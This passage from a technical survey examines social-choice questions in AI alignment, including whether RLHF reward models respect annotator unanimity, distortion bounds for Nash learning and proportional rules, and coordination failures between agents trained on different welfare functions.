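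The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies wᵢ by γᵢ and may rescale all the weights together. It only has to remember one extra number per party. In the example, weights of 1 and 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after a day. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

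Consistency disadvantages the less patient party. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work, because the agent is still following the plan that was best on the first day. If each day stands for a new generation, the first generation's preferences determine the plan for all later generations.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights also drift back towards their current starting values at every step. In one example, preferences gradually shift over ten steps towards occasional play. Judged by the first day's preferences, an agent that ignores the past scores 2.635, and one that follows the first day's plan forever scores 3.200. With 90% of the weight on the inherited values at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This plan scores 3.105 by the first day's preferences, about 3% below the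 best possible, and gives later generations the occasional play they want.

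## Whether reward models respect unanimity among the people who train them

The objectives discussed so far take the parties' utilities as given and combine them. Developers of language models usually combine people's preferences earlier, when they train a single reward model on comparisons from many annotators. At a minimum, the reward model should respect unanimity, which is Pareto efficiency applied to this setting. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the model should score the preferred answer higher.

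### How a reward model combines preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer y has a reward r(y), and that an annotator picks y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the sum over all comparisons of

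log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If 60% of the choices favour y over z, the best-fitting reward function r has r(y) − r(z) = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit is the same whether everyone picks y 60% of the time, or 60% of people always prefer y and 40% always prefer z. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the second case the training loss acts as a voting rule.

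When every answer can have its own reward, that rule is the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its chance of winning against an answer drawn at random from the same pool, where an answer ties with itself. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of annotators who prefer y to z.

The right side is y's Borda score. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so the rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores.

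If everyone ranks y above z, then anyone who prefers z to a third answer also prefers y to that answer. Unanimity therefore holds, because y does at least as well as z against every other answer and always beats z itself.

If three of five annotators rank three answers x, y, z and the other two rank them y, z, x, then x beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. Answer y beats x 40% of the time and z every time, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward even though most annotators rank x first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics think this rewards blandness.

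The Borda count's ranking of two answers can also depend on which other answers are in the pool, which violates Arrow's independence condition. If the pool includes three rewordings of y, x still wins 60% of its comparisons, but y now wins only 58% because it wins just half of those against its rewordings. So x gets the highest reward. Language models produce many such near-copies. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must first decide how to measure closeness.

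### How linear rewards break unanimity

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it cannot store a separate reward for each one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which each answer has a fixed list of features x and a reward θ·x, with only the weights θ learned in training. A developer gets such a model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer and training only that layer. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights. Ge and colleagues prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of other convex losses, can violate unanimity by failing to rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers it. The learned reward can also contradict the majority's ranking even when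 some linear reward would reproduce that ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduce the problem to one annotator and three answers. With numbers filled in, the answers have these features:

- a: (1, 0)
- b: (0, 0)
- c: (−0.1, 0.1)

The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), so answers a, b and c are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to them, and they rank a first, c second and b last. Suppose the reward model's weights θ must have length 1. The θ with the lowest loss is then about (0.998, 0.055), which gives a reward of 0.998 to a, 0 to b and −0.094 to c. The reward model therefore ranks b above c, although the only annotator prefers c. The annotator's own weights, scaled to length 1, rank all three answers correctly but have a higher loss.

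| Comparison | Loss with the annotator's weights | Loss with the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ to a budget. Answers b and c have almost the same features, so no θ of length 1 can separate their rewards by more than 0.14, and getting their order right barely lowers the loss. The other two comparisons involve large differences, both mainly in the first feature, so using almost the whole budget on that feature lowers the loss most. The frequency of a comparison also matters. The best fit still gets the order of b and c wrong when their comparison appears seven times in the data, but gets it right when it appears eight times.

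With one annotator and no limit on θ, the mistake would disappear, because scaling up the annotator's own weights drives every loss towards zero. Disagreement between annotators limits θ even when no bound is imposed. When some prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss includes a term for each order, so a large gap between the rewards of a and b, in either direction, makes one of those terms large.

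In the counterexample by Ge and colleagues, two thirds of the annotators have weights (1, 1) and the rest have weights (−1, 0). The two groups rank answers at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders, and the Bradley-Terry fit is about (0.47, 0), which ignores the second feature. Ge and colleagues then add slightly altered copies of the answers, which barely change the fit. If one copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.001, 0.002), both groups prefer it to the original, but the reward model gives it a lower score.

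### More flexible models and better data

A reward model that can fit more complicated patterns may still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three annotators. Their construction uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree could rank the answers in any one of these examples correctly, since it could give each answer whatever reward the unrestricted fit requires. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are bounded, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

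Changing the data can help more. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features. Linear training respects unanimity, even for answers outside the training data, if these differences have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and if at least two annotators' weights point in different directions. Under these conditions, each annotator's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights. If θ contradicted a unanimous preference, turning it towards that preference could bring it closer to every annotator's weights and so lower every annotator's loss.

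It is easy to make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions matter, because unanimity can fail when directions are evenly spread but lengths vary with direction. Training on data that meets both conditions can still contradict the majority's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, since a rule that always follows the majority must switch completely from one group's weights to the other's when the first group's share drops from just above half to just below it.

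Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the data alone and relax the model. They add a separate correction εᵧ, called slack, to each answer's reward:

r(y) = θ·xᵧ + εᵧ.

A linear program then finds the smallest total absolute slack for which the rewards rank every unanimous pair correctly by a margin of at least η. It does the same for majority preferences, after dropping some if they form a cycle. The weights in θ must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling them up could make the slack look arbitrarily small.

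The total slack for m answers is at most about ηm²/4, because the corrections alone could space the answers η apart. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need half that much slack. If the designer shrinks the margin η in proportion to 1/m², the total stays bounded for any number of answers.

New answers have no correction, so a deployed model can score them using only θ·x. A second version of the program therefore also penalises θ for each pair that θ·x alone fails to rank by the required margin. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The test used 500 questions and 768 features per statement.

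| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Linear part of the slack method | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Total violations fell by 16.12 percentage points. Most of the drop was in violations of majority preferences, which the Bradley-Terry loss is not designed to follow. With unrestricted rewards, minimizing that loss would reproduce the Borda ranking, which can overrule a majority, as the example with x, y and z shows. The drop in reversed unanimous pairs is smaller but more relevant to Pareto efficiency. These figures all come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they do not measure how well either method ranks new statements.

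It is uncertain how far these results apply to real reward models. Developers often train the features along with the final layer, and Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as an analytically convenient special case. The theorems show only that failures can occur in examples built to produce them. The 2.24% rate comes from a linear model on general-purpose sentence features. Complete agreement is also rare when there are many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since an answer that is worse on every principle should never get the higher reward.

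Even small reversals can matter after the second stage of training. In the usual formulation, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. In the example with one annotator, b's reward exceeds c's by only 0.094. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of b's probability to c's by about 2.6.

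### What comparisons reveal about welfare

A reward model that respects unanimity can still produce low average utility, because comparisons reveal the order of people's preferences better than their strength. Suppose two equally large groups get utilities of (1, 0) from one answer, (0, 1) from another and (0.9, 0.9) from a compromise. If people always pick the answer they prefer, every pair of answers splits the population in half. The split would be the same if the compromise gave only (0.1, 0.1), even though it would then have the lowest average utility of the three answers instead of the highest.

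Real choices are noisier, and the noise carries some information about strength of preference, since people choose more consistently when they care more. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much welfare a training method can still lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

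Some distortion is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose 19.9% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer, while everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.1 from each other answer. The minority prefers a to any given alternative 99.3% of the time and the majority does so 37.8% of the time, which averages to half. Comparisons between any two other answers also split evenly, so if each person makes only one comparison, the data don't distinguish a from the rest. But a has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of every other answer. When there are many answers, no method is likely to pick a.

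Because σ flattens out, the minority's preference, though ten times as strong as the majority's, moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half. When β is small, σ is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so average choices reflect average utilities almost exactly. As β grows, choices show more reliably which option a person prefers but less about how strongly they prefer it.

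If each person makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model always chooses the Borda winner, and they prove an upper bound for it equal to the square of this expression.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
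|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the Borda winner's distortion is at least about β, or twice the lowest possible.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy must stay close to the starting model. Suppose one of three answers is common in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never produces it. The fitted rewards then mostly reflect how the other two answers fare against that one, so they can rank those two in the wrong order, even though the policy has to choose between them. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

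### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes learning a model of which answers people prefer in a direct comparison, instead of a single reward. Two policies then compete to produce the answers people prefer, and training approaches the equilibrium of this game. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. The experiments apply the method to summarising text.

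If a majority prefers one answer to every other, the unrestricted equilibrium always gives that answer. With the five annotators above, it always gives x. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each by the same margin, it gives each answer a third of the time. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when the policy must stay close to the starting model. At equilibrium, its answers win at least half of their comparisons with those of any other permitted policy, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. For any two answers, the shape of σ gives

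share preferring y to z − ½ ≤ β × (U(y)/4 − ℓU(z)),

where U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Let y come from the Nash policy π and z from π*. The left side then averages at least 0, so U(π)/4 must be at least ℓU(π*). The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

This guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a small group may still do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to services that know which groups each user belongs to and can answer different users differently. The groups may overlap, so treating each combination of K groups separately could require solving up to 2^K problems. Their method keeps one distribution over answers for each group, combines those of the user's groups, and updates them after that user's single comparison. With enough data, every group's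 distortion is at most the bound of Gölz and colleagues, measured against the best fixed mix of answers for that group. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it got about 93% of its benchmark utility instead of 78%. Some of the gain comes from using information about group membership, since ordinary Nash learning gives everyone the same mix of answers. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can improve on the original bound.

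Distortion measures only average utility, but a designer may prefer to maximise the product of utilities. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is not enough to tell which of two answers has the higher product, because an even split may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population disagree strongly. In linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. A designer could then maximise any welfare function.

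### Protecting minority preferences

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of annotators. The method assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that annotator's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time raising the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

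The first experiment tested how well a single reward model predicts two groups' choices. With equal numbers from each group, it predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, standing in for members of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the first group's figure and then the second's.

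| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal numbers | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Because the test used just 50 prompts, the only clear gain in that column is for the second group in P1.

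Maximin also depends on where zero lies on each group's reward scale. The annotators' choices cannot determine this, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change the group's predicted choices.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose proportional representation, which does not compare utilities between groups. Ideally, the policy would give each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise data do not reveal this share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks y first also prefers y to any given rival, so the share cannot exceed

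uᵧ = the lowest share of people who prefer y to any one rival.

The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to uᵧ. For the five annotators, u is 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0 for z, so the policy gives x 60% of the time and y 40%, matching their first choices. The match can be much looser with more answers, because no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share when there are M answers.

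The table compares the rules when the policy can assign any probability to each answer. Monotonicity means that moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes the policy less likely to give it. A majority winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.

| Rule | Unanimity | Monotonicity | Always gives the majority winner | Some probability for every group's favourite | Limit on manipulation |
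|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winner (RLHF) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Proportional rule | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

No rule can have a "yes" in both the third and fourth columns. With the five annotators, a rule that always chooses the majority winner x never chooses y, which two of them rank first. The last column concerns groups that misreport their preferences. Under the proportional rule, a group with share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. This limit is loose, since it would allow a fifth of the population to get its favourite 60% of the time.

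Kim and colleagues tested the rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Proportionality here is the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices.

| Rule | Wins against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

A designer can trade one aim for the other with a parameter that shifts probability towards answers with higher uᵧ. When the parameter is at its upper limit, the rule always gives the majority winner if there is one.

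The same trade-off between win rate and proportionality appeared when Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on artificial preferences about colours. The proportional rule's answers beat those of the original model 61.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for direct preference optimisation, a version of RLHF without a separate reward model. Proportionality was 0.09 for the proportional rule and 0 for direct preference optimisation. On prompts where two groups preferred different writing styles, the proportional rule won 84.0% of the time with a proportionality of 0.50, and direct preference optimisation won 84.8% of the time with a proportionality of 0.38. GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited, and Kim and colleagues think errors in its judgements may have hidden part of the trade-off.

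## Whether systems trained on different welfare functions can cooperate

In every case so far, one designer has chosen the objective. But two companies might each train an agent to negotiate on its behalf and release it without consulting the other. If the agents follow different but defensible welfare functions, they may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Stastny and colleagues named this problem normative disagreement in 2021.

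### Two concerts

The main example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. The table lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| Outcome | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Both choose Stravinsky | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Different choices | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

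In the symmetric version, players who can see the same coin toss can use it to choose the concert, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. This plan has the highest minimum and the highest product of expected payoffs. It also ties for the highest sum, which is 5 under any lottery between the two concerts. Separately trained agents therefore have an obvious plan to converge on, whether they maximize the minimum, the product or the sum.

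In the asymmetric version, the rules lead to different outcomes. If both players attend Bach with probability p and both attend Stravinsky otherwise, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p.

- The sum is 4 + p, which is highest when they always choose Bach.
- The minimum is 2 − p, which is highest when they always choose Stravinsky.
- The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = ½, where the players expect 3 and 1.5.

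If player 1's agent follows the sum and player 2's follows the minimum, they go to different concerts and both get zero. An agent that follows the product obeys the coin, so it goes to the same concert as either of the others only half the time. The players' expected payoffs are (2, 0.5) if the product agent's partner follows the sum and (1, 1) if its partner follows the minimum. In each pairing, both players would get more if their agents agreed on either of the two rules. Each pairing is therefore Pareto inefficient, even though each rule is efficient when both agents follow it.

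A small disagreement can be just as harmful. Garrido-Merchán considers two agents dividing a pie, where the first agent's utility is its share and the second's is the square root of its share. Maximising the product of their utilities gives the first agent 66.7% of the pie, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. Suppose each agent claims the share its own rule assigns, and both get nothing if the claims are incompatible. If the first agent follows the product rule and the second follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, they claim 66.7% and 38.2%, more than the whole pie, so both get nothing. If they swap rules, they claim 61.8% and 33.3%, and they reach a deal with about 5% left over.

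### Experiments with separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues compared two kinds of game. Games of the first kind, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and a grid world called the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The second kind included repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and an asymmetric Coin Game. In this version of the Coin Game, both agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only one agent can collect each "disagreement coin". Always collecting cooperation coins maximises total reward but benefits one agent more. A rule that also gives weight to equality lets the disadvantaged agent take some disagreement coins.

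The experiments used two learning algorithms. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its opponent learns, and has no explicit welfare function. The other, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish defection. The welfare function was either the sum of the agents' rewards or an inequality-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards.

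In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than jointly trained agents if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. The next table gives scores for amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was optimal under at least one of the two welfare functions. Agents labelled "either" could switch between the two welfare functions.

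| First agent's rule | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents followed different rules, they scored 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which agent had which rule, probably because their positions are unequal. If the disadvantaged agent is inequality-averse, it takes disagreement coins, and an advantaged agent that maximizes the sum of payoffs punishes this as defection. If the rules are swapped, the disadvantaged agent never takes those coins, though its partner would have allowed it.

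The evidence from LOLA is weaker. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different welfare concerns, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. But in the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA policies were egalitarian. After training, the researchers labelled the policies slightly closer to the highest total reward "utilitarian", and pairing these with the egalitarian policies caused little extra failure to cooperate. They also discarded some runs, including amTFT runs in which agents trained to maximize the sum of rewards learned the egalitarian outcome. All the amTFT agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators may not.

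### Agents that can switch rules

Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy as a remedy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version of amTFT holds a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different welfare function, it picks again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in its set. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent could switch, and to 0.91 when the first could.

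However, flexible agents are exploitable. An agent that accepts either rule will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Suppose that two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time and that switching takes negligible time. The designers then face this choice:

| | Player 2's agent is flexible | Player 2's agent insists on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent is flexible | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
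| Player 1's agent insists on the sum | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each designer does best by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. This is the game of Chicken, so the designers now have a bargaining problem about how flexible to make their agents. Simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) show the advantage of stubbornness in a similar two-option game, where learning agents had to adapt to agents that had no reason to change their behaviour when they received no reward.

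Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Suppose that when both agents follow the same rule, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. If player 1's agent follows the sum and player 2's follows the minimum, player 1 cannot get more than 2, because otherwise player 1 would gain by switching to the sum when both agents follow the minimum. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot get more than 1. They can therefore expect at most (2, 1), which they would get by attending each concert together a third of the time and failing to meet the rest of the time. Any agent that does better against partners with other rules gives some partner a reason to exploit it.

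### Compromises that resist exploitation

An older forum post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a way to approach this limit. An agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. In the concert example, player 1 considers (4, 1) fair and player 2 considers (2, 2) fair. Both could accept (1.9, 0.9), because player 2 gets less than the 1 that player 1 considers fair for it, and player 1 gets less than the 2 that player 2 considers fair for it. Exaggerating its own fair share does not help an agent, because the other side's idea of fairness caps what the agent can get.

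A commenter suggested going all the way to (2, 1), where each player gets what the other considers fair for it. Another commenter objected that a player would then lose nothing by giving the other less, so even slight spite could ruin the deal. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each further demand slightly lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

Programs that can read each other's code can also renegotiate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that first make their usual demands and, if these conflict, look for an outcome better for both. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the concert example, this approach therefore also guarantees player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1, their payoffs from giving in completely.

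### Agreeing in advance

Designers could avoid the conflict by agreeing on a bargaining rule before training, but they would have to bargain over the rule, since player 1 does better under the sum and player 2 under the minimum. Agreeing on a procedure, such as taking turns to lead, is not neutral either. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that taking turns maximises the minimum payoff in a repeated symmetric version of the game. In the asymmetric version, taking turns gives players 1 and 2 average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Maximising the product gives the same result, but player 2 would get more under the minimum.

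*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can become more likely to reach a chosen set of equilibria when agents account for how their partners learn. Even with better learning algorithms, someone still has to supply the criterion for choosing that set.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for commitments that players can accept without agreeing on what is fair or on what would otherwise happen. The players replace their game with one that has the same strategic structure but makes every outcome at least as good for both. In one example, each payoff v in a game of Chicken becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Each player's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2, and the best payoff stays at 5. The players achieve this by committing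 to use an option that one of them would never choose alone, and to make payments to each other.

Without payments, this method cannot help in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, even if players can also commit to destroy some of their own utility. Neither (4, 1) nor (2, 2) can be improved for one player without making the other worse off, so the payoffs in both outcomes must stay the same. To preserve the game's strategic structure, the method can only change each player's payoffs by a linear function of the form ax + b. If such a function leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, so (0, 0) cannot improve either.

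Payments make an improvement possible. The players could make these commitments:

- If both choose Bach, they attend it and get (4, 1), as before.
- If both choose Stravinsky, they attend Bach and player 1 pays player 2 one unit, which gives (3, 2).
- If they choose differently, they attend Stravinsky with probability ½ and player 2 pays player 1 one unit, which gives expected payoffs of (2, 0).

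Player 1's payoffs are now half the old ones plus 2, and player 2's are unchanged. Neither player is worse off in any outcome, but only player 1 gains. The guarantee assumes that the agents play the new game as they would have played the old one, and agents trained on welfare functions might not. An agent that maximizes the sum of payoffs used to prefer Bach by 5 to 4, but now both concerts total 5. If it switches to Stravinsky while its partner still chooses Bach, the players get (2, 0) instead of (4, 1).

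### Language models that negotiate

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment with current language models. A direct test would be to train models separately on different welfare functions and then pair them in an asymmetric game.

The closest study is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), in which two language-model agents debated for three rounds how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent received documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory, while the other had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The study therefore never paired two agents that each had a defensible rule. The agents with frameworks partly corrected their partners' bias. However, they did not consistently maximise their assigned welfare functions, which suggests that repeating the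 2021 experiment would need more than written instructions.

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, varied the agents' objectives more directly. Two copies of Gemma3-12B bargained over road space for self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Each either sought the largest share for its own side or considered both sides' needs. They reached agreement in 69.4% of 1,080 trials, and generally more often when at least one agent considered both sides' needs. They agreed less often when the two groups of vehicles were equally large. This does not refute the argument that symmetry helps, because unequal groups also had an obvious solution, which was to divide the space in proportion to the number of vehicles, as happened when talks failed.

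Other experiments use games in which symmetric welfare functions do not conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version of the concert game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), where flipping a shared coin would be fair. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy, and these models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an overly cooperative open model from OpenAI. Models trained with a method called Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greed. These games have only one kind of cooperation to defend, so the method has not been tested where agents must choose between two.

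Language models may need less joint training than the agents of 2021. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two models' scores with copies of themselves, whereas older reinforcement learning agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners. This result is relevant to the slight losses when separately trained agents have the same welfare function, but not to the larger losses when their welfare functions differ, because Hanabi players have no rewards to divide among themselves.

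When there is something to divide, language models usually reach agreement, but often a poor one. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. Claude came close to the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time, and only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and roughly equal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models correctly worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this knowledge. Opening offers shaped the final deals more than the parties' utilities did.

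*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) likewise found that language models accepted most offers, while people's concessions reflected norms of fairness. An agent that accepts most offers will rarely lose a deal over a disagreement about fairness. But like the flexible agents of 2021, it lets the more stubborn partner choose the rule.

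## Which principles people and language models choose

Designers who favour different welfare functions may have no argument that settles which one is right. One proposal is to use considered human judgement to choose between them. In *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) argued that a theory of justice should be tested against evidence, like any other theory, and that the relevant evidence is what people judge to be just.

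### The same utilities described as needs or tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both care only about the vitamin. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados provides 1,200 and 600 milligrams, the highest possible sum and product. Maximin requires moving four grapefruit from Jones to Smith, so that each gets 800 milligrams.

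Another group saw the same numbers presented as tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and never buys avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Further versions lowered the amount Smith would pay. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

| Version | Respondents | Highest sum and product | Maximin | Half of each fruit to each person | Other |
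|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, Smith gets 50 mg | 163 | 2 | **82** | 8 | 8 |
| Needs, Smith gets 20 mg | 146 | 3 | **82** | 4 | 11 |
| Needs, Smith gets 9.1 mg | 52 | 12 | **38** | 17 | 33 |
| Tastes, Smith pays 50 cents | 122 | **35** | 28 | 9 | 28 |
| Tastes, Smith pays 20 cents | 102 | **47** | 6 | 12 | 35 |

Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, typically aged 18 to 23. Each had five minutes to answer one question at the end of an entrance examination. Economists and economics graduate students gave almost identical answers to the original question about needs.

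With Smith's figure at 50, the needs and tastes versions have the same feasible set. A rule based only on utilities must therefore recommend the same division in both, but the respondents chose different divisions. This supports Sen's complaint that utilities leave out morally relevant information.

A welfarist can reply that the price someone would pay does not measure wellbeing, so the utilities in the two versions only look the same. Someone who maximises the sum or the minimum could then put the tastes on a different scale and reach a different division. The reply is less useful to someone who maximises the product, because their choice does not depend on units.

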